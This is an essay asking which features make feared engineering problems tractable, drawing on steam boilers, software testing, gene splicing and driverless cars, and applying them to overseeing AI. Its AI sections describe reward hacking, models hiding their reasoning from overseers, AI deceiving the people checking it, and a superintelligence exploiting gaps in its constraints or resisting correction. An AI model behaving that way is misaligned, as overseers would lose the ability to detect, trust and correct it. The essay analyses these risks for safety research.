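# What predicts whether a feared engineering problem will prove tractable, and what this implies for overseeing AI

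## The question and the terms it uses

Some engineering problems that experts expected to be severe have turned out to be manageable, while others have stayed hard for decades. In the 1940s aircraft shook violently and lost control as they neared the speed of sound, and some engineers doubted that any aeroplane could pass it safely. The American pilot Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in level flight in October 1947, and within ten years air forces were routinely flying supersonic fighters. Computer security, by contrast, has remained hard. In 1970 specialists advising the US Defense Department warned that no existing technology could secure a computer open to outside users. More than fifty years later intruders still get in, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, criminal groups now use artificial intelligence (AI) in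 their attacks.

Could anyone have told these two problems apart beforehand? Several writers on technology have proposed features that would make a problem easier to solve: cheap and safe tests, fast feedback, the absence of an opponent, growth in small steps, and failures that people can survive and repair. If these features do predict which problems can be solved, they should also help predict whether people can keep overseeing AI systems as those systems become more capable than their overseers, which nobody yet knows.

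A *feared problem* is a technical difficulty that informed people expected to be severe or unsolvable. It is *tractable* if people can solve it well enough for the intended use, with the time, money and knowledge they have. The same fault can be tolerable in one use and not in another. For instance, current techniques make AI systems fabricate information less often, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that failure rates remain too high for many high-stakes settings. A problem that takes forty years to solve is also not tractable for people who need a solution in five.

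A *predictor* is a feature of a problem that people can observe before the outcome and that supposedly raises or lowers the chance that the problem proves tractable. The feature must be observable beforehand because anyone can look back at a solved problem and find something easy about it.

### Why a fear may not come true

Sometimes the danger was never real. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that such a reaction could not sustain itself, so nobody had to engineer anything to prevent it.

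Steam boilers, by contrast, really did burst and kill people. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the difficulty of making AI safe, briefly describes how engineers dealt with this. They invented and improved the safety valve, tested materials, wrote construction codes and sent out inspectors, and physicists developed thermodynamics along the way. By about 1900 steam engines had a reasonable safety record.

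A fear can also fade because people give up the dangerous use. Lead in petrol made engines run more smoothly but poisoned people who breathed the exhaust. Nobody found a way to burn leaded petrol safely, so governments banned it from cars, one country after another, and refiners turned to other additives.

Only the boilers are evidence of tractability. The atmosphere was never going to burn, and engineers had to work around the lead problem because they could not solve it. A list of feared disasters that did not happen will usually include all these kinds of case, so anyone reassured by the whole list will overestimate how often engineers solve such problems. The cases are hard to sort because a danger that engineers removed and one that never existed can look the same afterwards, which is why people still argue about the Y2K date fault.

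### The design loop

Most of the proposed predictors can be understood as conditions for *iterative design*, which means trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI safety, describes this as the normal method in most technical fields, and one that people are good at. The loop can be split into four steps: build, observe, diagnose and change. For example, a boilermaker builds a boiler, runs it and sees it burst. The boilermaker then works out whether the plate, the valve or the water level was to blame, corrects the fault and builds again.

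The loop is attractive because people can use it on things they do not understand. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them.

Each of the five main predictors protects a different part of the loop. Cheap and safe tests protect the building step, since a workshop that can wreck a hundred prototypes without serious loss can try a hundred designs. Fast feedback protects observation. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives leaded petrol as its example of feedback that came too slowly, because engineers could not see the harm by trying the fuel in a laboratory, and a test that revealed it would have had to run for decades on a large scale. Growth in small steps helps mainly with diagnosis. If this year's boiler differs from last year's only in its working pressure, and it bursts, the engineer knows to suspect the pressure.

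The absence of an opponent matters most once someone has made a change. An engineer who fits a new valve to a boiler doesn't face an opponent looking for a way around it, as a locksmith does when a burglar studies a new lock. Survivable failures allow the loop to continue, because they leave someone with the means to build again. However, the predictors match the steps only loosely. An opponent may hide faults from observers as well as defeat repairs, and an explosion that destroys the workshop also destroys the evidence of its cause.

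### What overseeing an AI system involves

A large AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Developers train it in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever it predicts badly. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and researchers still poorly understand how these models work internally.

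The second stage, post-training, prepares the model for use. Much of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the developer's software rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. The rewards may come from human judgements of which answers are better, or from automatic checks where a task has a right answer, as in mathematics and programming. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, so a model may learn to score highly without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

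An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many evaluations before releasing a model, typically alternating between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so they already work by the design loop. Their observation step has a known weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

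*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend, including where they cannot check. *AI oversight*, one way to achieve this, means people judging what an AI system does and correcting it, in training and in use, with whatever tools help them.

Some fears about alignment have already faded, for different reasons. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, gives his own account of them in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). At the start of 2024, he put the chance that pre-training alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10%. By late 2025 he had lowered it to between 1 and 5%, because models that had learned only to predict still behaved as predictors, without goals of their own, even as they grew much larger. This fear faded without anyone fixing a problem, so we learn little about tractability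 from it. Reward hacking is more like the case of the boilers, because models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, and researchers have since found some methods that reduce the effect.

The fear about oversight itself is that overseers will be less capable than the systems they oversee. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly ever spot a grandmaster's. Hubinger connects this to the loop. When people can reliably tell from the record of what a model did whether something went wrong, they can fix the fault and check again. They can't reliably tell when the system is smarter than they are, because its work may be too complex to follow and its flaws too subtle to catch. *Scalable oversight* means methods intended to let people judge work that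 they could not judge unaided.

Hubinger thought in 2025 that this difficulty had not really arisen, and that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. A year later there is at least one clear exception. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. Yet no human fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician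 James Maynard remarked in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People can trust that result because proof checkers can verify mathematical arguments mechanically. Most work has no equivalent, so an overseer who cannot follow an AI system's business strategy, or its design for the next AI system, has no program that can verify it.

### A scale of difficulty

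People who work on alignment disagree widely about how hard it will be. Anthropic set out three scenarios in 2023. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and developers must not build very advanced systems. If they held back, they would avoid catastrophe because the dangerous systems would not exist, much as cars stopped spreading lead because their fuel no longer contained it.

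Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the range as a diagram with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP, and impossible. Others in the field often cite it. Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P vs. NP is the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The labels are suggestive, but what they measure is not obvious. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to clarify this by using AI chatbots' estimates of the labour behind each one, counting only the safety work in the case of steam.

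| Problem | Estimated person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, still open | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years |
| AI safety, unfinished | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years |

These figures are very rough, and the chatbots' answers for AI safety differed several-fold, but the gap between Apollo and everything else is far too wide for errors of that size to close. P versus NP is to the right of Apollo on the scale, as the harder problem, although it has taken something like a thousandth of the labour. So the scale can be read as an amount of work only up to Apollo. Beyond that point, it measures how much a problem depends on a new idea that money and staff cannot be relied on to produce.

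The essay concludes that AI safety is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo, that the field has done perhaps 10 to 20% of the work, and that at the present pace it will very likely not finish in time. A problem of middling difficulty on Olah's scale can still fail the test of tractability if it isn't solved by the deadline.

Hubinger is less willing to rule out Apollo. If alignment requires only that developers train away faults they can easily detect, he places it at the trivial or steam engine level and expects them to succeed. But he is unsure whether the faults will stay easy to detect. The misaligned models that researchers have caught so far were easy to detect, often because they wrote out their bad reasons before answering. Success with these models is little evidence that developers will succeed with models that hide their reasons well. Anthropic similarly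 warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

The scale measures the size of a problem, but two problems of the same size can differ in whether people can work through them by trial and error. Boilermakers had two centuries of explosions to learn from, and each explosion left other boilermakers to study it. The prospects for a problem of the same size would be much worse if the first serious failure left nobody able to correct it.

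## Who proposed the predictors, and on what grounds

Most of the predictors are older than the worry about AI. Economists arrived at some of them by asking why certain fields improve much faster than others. Political scientists and lawyers arrived at others by asking why dangerous technologies had done less harm than people feared. Writers on AI later drew up their own lists, mostly from kinds of engineering notorious for going wrong.

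### Why computing races ahead and teaching does not

The economist Richard Nelson (2002) asked in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* why people have become vastly better at processing information but hardly better at teaching children or managing firms. Progress in medicine was also uneven. Doctors had learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not breast or prostate cancer.

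Some needs go unmet because meeting them isn't profitable. Drug companies, for example, neglect certain tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But many other unmet needs would be very profitable to meet, so Nelson looked for another cause. He and a colleague had earlier found that industries advance faster when they draw on stronger sciences, but this didn't explain why some sciences are stronger. He tentatively proposes that a useful science develops where people can experiment on the technology itself and get sharp, reliable results.

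For such experiments, engineers must be able to take the technology out of its normal surroundings and work on it under controlled conditions, as aircraft designers did in wind tunnels and chemical engineers do in pilot plants. The results must hold in real use, so the design must either tolerate the conditions that vary outside the laboratory or be shielded from them. Other people must be able to repeat the results and build on them. Even then, Nelson adds, nobody can be sure that a design is satisfactory until it has been in service.

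Sailors learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. They could act on the discovery because lime juice is a definite substance, and an instruction to drink it is hard to get wrong. But researchers can't describe a good lesson precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. How well a lesson works for a child depends on the other children in the room and on life at home, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. When a method has worked in an experimental school, teachers elsewhere have usually struggled to repeat the success.

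People can sometimes change a problem so that it meets the conditions. Factory managers once coordinated work largely through skill and personal authority, but they then broke the jobs into explicit routines and handed many of them to machines, which engineers could experiment on. Nelson doubts that schools could go very far this way, because that would suppress differences between children that people value.

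Nelson calls this a preliminary exploration, and the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of contrasts between fields whose progress he already knew, and a correlation that would also appear if fast-moving industries attracted good scientists. Breast cancer is a useful addition because its treatments are physical, like lime juice, yet doctors argued for decades over which of them worked. Nelson takes this as support for his view that unclear feedback is enough to stall a field. The argument may be circular, since one sign of unclear feedback is that experts haven't settled the question.

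*The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*, an undated set of slides on the same argument, lists two conditions that the essay does not. One is a strong "core" of routines that already give reliable results and still work when the setting changes a little. The other is clear, stable criteria for good performance that are fairly easy to apply. The slides also give the vaccines that followed Louis Pasteur's and Robert Koch's work on infectious disease as a case where practice did well on a shallow scientific base.

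### Three rules for a technological fix

In December 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, turned this line of thought into advice for governments. Their article in the journal *Nature* gave three rules for telling which social problems technology can fix. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces them, and in plainer words they are:

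1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine's effect depends little on who gives the injection, so vaccination routinely succeeds even in an American health system they considered dysfunctional. Its benefits are also hard to dispute. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they thought this clarity allowed doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers to act together. Some people have opposed vaccines from the beginning, but their opposition has not stopped the technology from improving. No method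 of teaching reading has won comparable acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teachers had become more effective at it over a century.

The third rule concerns a *working core*, an existing technique that already does part of the job reliably and that people can improve piece by piece. The first vaccine came from folk wisdom and trial and error more than two hundred years ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since. The rule explains this later progress well, but it helps little with a problem for which nobody has yet found a core. Before the first vaccine, preventing disease by vaccination would also have failed the rule.

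Unlike Nelson's essay, the rules came with a recommendation about an unsolved problem. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and concluded that research should concentrate on removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Nobody in 2008 knew how either technology would fare, so this recommendation tested the rules in a way that the comparison of vaccines with reading could not. Sarewitz also told ASU News that research on problems that don't satisfy the rules should be expected to succeed only in the long term, with a significant chance that it never would.

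### Why dangerous technologies had done less harm than expected

The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked in *Averting Catastrophe* why civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite decades of dire warnings. They had good reason to expect one. A mistake with a global pollutant puts billions of people at risk, and some of the damage is irreversible. The harm may also take a long time to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, for example, took about twenty-five years to accumulate. And more than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use, too many for anyone to monitor them all.

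Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, the splicing of genes from one organism into another (recombinant DNA), damage to the ozone layer, and the greenhouse effect. They had assumed that American regulators had botched the job. Instead they found five sensible strategies, though in no case did the regulators apply all of them fully:

- protecting against the worst outcomes, for instance by containing an accident or designing equipment to withstand errors;
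- erring on the side of caution while the size of a risk is unknown;
- testing for the danger in advance where possible;
- setting priorities among risks too numerous to treat equally;
- learning from the mistakes that happen anyway.

These strategies are responses to a problem, not predictors of whether it will prove tractable. Their link to the predictors is clearest where the same strategy led to different results. When biologists began splicing genes in the 1970s, the US National Institutes of Health banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers simulated the worst cases under controlled conditions, thousands of experiments passed without any known harm to health, and officials gradually lifted all the bans and most of the other restrictions. Nuclear regulators began similarly, with containment and large safety margins, but had to tighten their rules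 over the years.

Morone and Woodhouse attribute the difference to the problems themselves. The risks of gene splicing were easier to contain and test than those of nuclear reactors. Engineers could deliberately melt down a large reactor in a remote place, but a meltdown can take many courses and one test would reveal only a few of them. So they had to settle for studying parts of the problem. Many had feared, for example, that letting water boil in a reactor would make it unstable. In the early 1950s, engineers let it boil in small experimental reactors and found that the reactors stayed under control.

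Morone and Woodhouse admit that there are other possible explanations for the absence of catastrophe. The United States may have been lucky, or the harm may not have emerged yet. Because they chose only cases without a catastrophe, they could not check whether places that neglected the five strategies did worse. Their study also covers only the United States, so it excludes the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people. The greenhouse effect had no outcome to explain, since they expected no harm from it for at least half a century. They also acknowledge that regulators could learn from their errors partly because those errors did less harm than anyone had reason to expect.

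*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson (2016), covers some of the same cases but includes successes as well as failures. He begins with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people know too little about its dangers to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, too many people depend on it or profit from it. Parson thinks the dilemma is real but that societies have often coped with it, and he identifies three kinds of risk they have managed comparatively well.

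One kind of risk Parson describes comes from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A new engine's exhaust, for example, consists of known substances that behave in known ways, and regulators already have rules for them. Another kind comes from complex systems with precaution built into their equipment and routines, such as nuclear power or civil aviation. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so they are hard to study, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. The remaining kind is extreme risk from scientific research itself. Parson's examples are gene splicing, experiments to make deadly influenza viruses spread between mammals, and particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Knowledge is weakest in these cases, but public funders can halt the work while experts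 assess it.

Societies have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, such as the destruction of ozone by chemicals once thought harmless. Parson considers the novelty of the mechanism a better predictor of trouble than the novelty of the technology. Societies have also struggled to manage risks that depend on how people choose to use an invention, and the risks of broad, loosely defined technologies, among which he includes AI.

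Parson's most surprising example of success is nuclear power, which he defends by comparing deaths. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl soon killed roughly 35 people, and experts project about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Parson accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters. His evidence on dangerous research is weaker still. Of his three examples, only gene splicing and the colliders had gone ahead, and he allows that in both cases humanity may have been reckless and lucky.

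### The lists written with AI in view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods. Their chapter "A Cursed Problem" draws on space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security to explain why they think aligning such a system is so hard.

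Engineers cannot reproduce Mars on Earth, and once a probe has left they cannot fetch it back for repair. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same difficulty in alignment, which they describe as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so developers can test their ideas on it. After the gap, those ideas have to work the first time. (Yudkowsky took up the point again in 2026 with the Viking 1 lander, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*.)

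The other two fields supply most of what the chapter calls "curses". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, names five: speed, narrow margins, self-amplification, complications and edge cases. A reactor shows several of these at once. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms, so the reaction depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new splittings that each one causes. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. If the factor exceeds 1 by about 0.65%, the reaction grows too fast for anyone to respond. In computer security, an attacker looks for an unusual case that the designer overlooked. A superintelligence might look for such cases in the constraints its developers placed on it.

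Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people got through one such problem. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the book's website, recounts how Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. It had no containment building, and labourers waiting for their military call-up had stacked the bricks. Fermi raised the multiplication factor only to 1.0006, and everything went as he had predicted. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, and then he shut the reactor down.

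Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that safety procedures could not have substituted for Fermi's understanding. They concede that he might have been wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because a form of lithium that physicists had thought inert took part in the reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood his reactor.

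Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not think alignment is impossible, however. In his review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler points out that they expect people could solve it given enough attempts, as with most scientific problems. They doubt that people will get enough attempts.

This depends on the gap being sharp. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that the book never makes clear why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to be fatal. If there is none, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Kraus also distrusts the choice of comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which AI is worse than nuclear weapons, which do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Someone else could reply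 that nuclear weapons descend from explosives and AI mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, on the book's website, grants that AI is easier in some ways. For instance, nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who really understood AI could choose a good deal about how it thinks.

Kraus is right that the comparisons prove less than they seem to. Each of the three fields lacks some helpful features but has others. Space engineers know the physics, and after losing a probe they can pay for another. Reactor operators have a good theory and decades of accidents to learn from, which helps explain how Parson can count nuclear power as a success while Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a warning. They argue that superintelligence would combine the worst difficulties of all three fields. No past project has combined them, so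 history can show that each difficulty is real but can't give a success rate for the combination.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from the design loop and lists ways it can break. For example, an AI system might gain power so suddenly that nobody gets a second attempt, deceive the people checking it, or cause harm that nobody notices.

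### Which authors name which features

| Feature that makes a problem easier | Authors on progress | Authors on technological risk | Authors on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests away from real use that carry over to it | Nelson | Morone and Woodhouse | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Clear feedback on what worked | Nelson; Sarewitz and Nelson | Morone and Woodhouse | Wentworth |
| Good understanding of the mechanism | Nelson | Parson | Yudkowsky and Soares |
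| Results that depend little on how people behave | Nelson; Sarewitz and Nelson | Parson | – |
| A working core | Sarewitz and Nelson; *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how* | – | – |
| Failures that people can contain or survive | – | Morone and Woodhouse; Parson | Yudkowsky and Soares; Wentworth |
| Few and competent operators | – | Parson | – |
| Processes slow enough for people to react | – | – | Yudkowsky and Soares |
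| No sudden jump in power | – | – | Yudkowsky and Soares; Wentworth |
| No opponent | – | – | Yudkowsky and Soares; Wentworth |

The authors agree most widely on testing, feedback and understanding, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Nelson helped write two of the lists, Parson draws on the same episodes in nuclear power and gene splicing as Morone and Woodhouse, and Yudkowsky and Wentworth belong to the same small community of AI safety writers. The authors also chose their cases differently. Nelson, Sarewitz and Parson compared fields that did well with fields that did badly, which is the better way to find out what separates them. Morone and Woodhouse looked only at disasters that had not happened, and Yudkowsky and Soares looked only at fields they considered hard.

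Some of the blanks come from the choice of subject. Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology and deliberate harm, so they had little reason to ask how an opponent changes a problem. They did come across one such case, pesticide resistance, which more than three hundred species of insects and their relatives had evolved by the mid-1970s, but they treated it as another error for regulators to learn from. Nelson doesn't discuss surviving failure because, in the fields he studied, everyone can try again after a failed experiment.

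Nelson was also asking about a different kind of failure. For him the bad outcome is that a field makes no progress, while for the writers on AI it is a disaster that ends the attempt. The same field can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Computing, for example, is Nelson's leading case of rapid progress, but it also includes computer security, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example of a hard problem.

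## Cheap and safe testing

Testing is one of the features the lists agree on most. People can run many trials if they are cheap, and can include the conditions they fear if the trials are safe. But statistics limits how much anyone can conclude from the results.

### What a clean run of tests proves

A valve that never sticks in 300 trials may still be faulty, since one that sticks once in a thousand uses would get through 300 trials about three times out of four. If the trials are independent and each has a chance p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in n trials at least 95% of the time, so statisticians take 3/n as the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence.

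By this rule, 300 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about three million support a claim that it is below one in a million. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineer needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

The rule holds only if the valve stays the same throughout and someone notices every failure. Above all, the trials must match the conditions of use. If the engineer tested the valve with cold water and customers use it with steam, another million trials with cold water won't help. The *test-to-use gap* is the difference between the conditions of a test and the conditions of use. It can be hard to spot in advance. For example, NASA probably lost its Mars Observer probe in 1993 because valves of a kind used on Earth satellites leaked during the much longer flight to Mars.

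### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Aviation authorities want critical equipment in airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

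Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies tested together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and few projects could afford more than ten copies.

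Fixing faults as they appear is of limited help, because the common faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some real large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

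Another idea was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to go wrong on the same ones.

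Trust in such a system has to rest on more than test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without a fault, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without one. To expect a million hours after that test, a person must essentially have expected a million hours before it.

In most engineering, confidence in a product's reliability comes from a well-tested theory, simple designs, small changes to trusted products and generous safety margins. These help less with software. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so testing one heavy load covers all the lighter ones, but a program that works for the inputs 8 and 10 may still fail for 9. Engineers can also design a system to rely less on its software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors were to assume that safety-critical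 software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however well it was built. Separate safety equipment had to provide any further reliability required. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which a laboratory can manage.

Aviation regulators judged software mainly by whether its makers had followed good practice. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, depended on computers for control in flight. According to *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems whose reliability people can check, the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate but, because nobody could prove that software met it, accepted evidence that fell far short of proof.

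The rate of fatal airliner accidents fell in the decades after Butler and Finelli wrote, although they had expected major disasters to become more frequent unless methods changed. Flawed control software did contribute to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Engineers can evidently build software that is much more reliable than they can prove in advance, but people found this out by flying in the aircraft.

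Cheaper computing has since changed the limits of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still held their earlier argument but noted that fast computers could now simulate very long tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that marks the results is correct. They also rejected a single limit for all systems. A program that receives one input a month is far easier to test than a flight computer that receives ten a second, because testers can simulate centuries of the program's use in days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

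### Gene splicing

Unlike software testers, the biologists who began splicing genes in the 1970s could run enough trials, but some feared that one trial might start an epidemic. They used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* to carry foreign genes, and a strain that picked up genes from a tumour virus might conceivably spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume them.

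They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed rules. The physical precautions ranged from working at an ordinary laboratory bench to working in a sealed building. As a biological precaution, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a weakened strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it could not get in the human gut and could not survive bile.

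For weakened hosts of this kind, the rules allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to keep a foreign gene going outside the laboratory. Supporting that limit takes 300 million trials without a failure, and a millilitre of culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. Biologists could therefore run enough trials in an afternoon, which aircraft engineers could not do, although trials on bacteria in the same flask are not fully independent because the bacteria share the same conditions.

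These precautions let researchers deliberately try something close to the worst case. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. They chose polyoma because mice catch it easily and the infection is easy to detect. In a high-containment laboratory, they fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. As such results came in, the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the 1970s.

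The polyoma experiment covered one virus in one kind of host, so it could not have settled the question on its own. Biologists also knew a great deal about the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which had lived in culture for half a century and had largely lost the ability to colonise people. The danger may never have been real, as with the fear of igniting the atmosphere, in which case cheap and safe tests merely allowed people to find this out.

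### Driverless cars

Fatal car crashes are a familiar danger, but they are rare for any one driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate was then about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Applying the 3/n rule to that rate, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do so. Measuring the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

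Waymo, the American company with the longest record of driverless service, went ahead without such a proof. It first ran its cars with human drivers ready to take over, then removed the drivers in a limited area and expanded from city to city. It also counted kinds of crashes that happen more often than fatal ones, so it needed fewer miles to compare its cars with human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles, with about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

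This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths. Even 127 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is over twice the human rate. Inferring that the cars also prevent deaths means assuming that deaths fall along with serious injuries. That is reasonable for ordinary crashes, but less so for a fault that a software update might introduce into every car at once. The record also applies only to the streets and weather in which the cars have driven.

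Much of the testing therefore happened while the cars were in use. Society could tolerate this because one car can harm only a few people, and its owner can then withdraw the others. In October 2023, a car belonging to Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and within days Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide.

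### What makes AI models easy to test

An AI model is easier to test than a car or a bacterium in several ways. Developers can make exact copies of it and run them side by side. A million copies could complete Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours of testing in a little over a year. Developers can also reset a model after each trial, so it carries no memory into the next, and they can repeat a trial with a single word changed to see what difference it makes. And because a model that answers email sees only text, they can test it on an invented inbox, where its mistakes don't affect anyone's real email.

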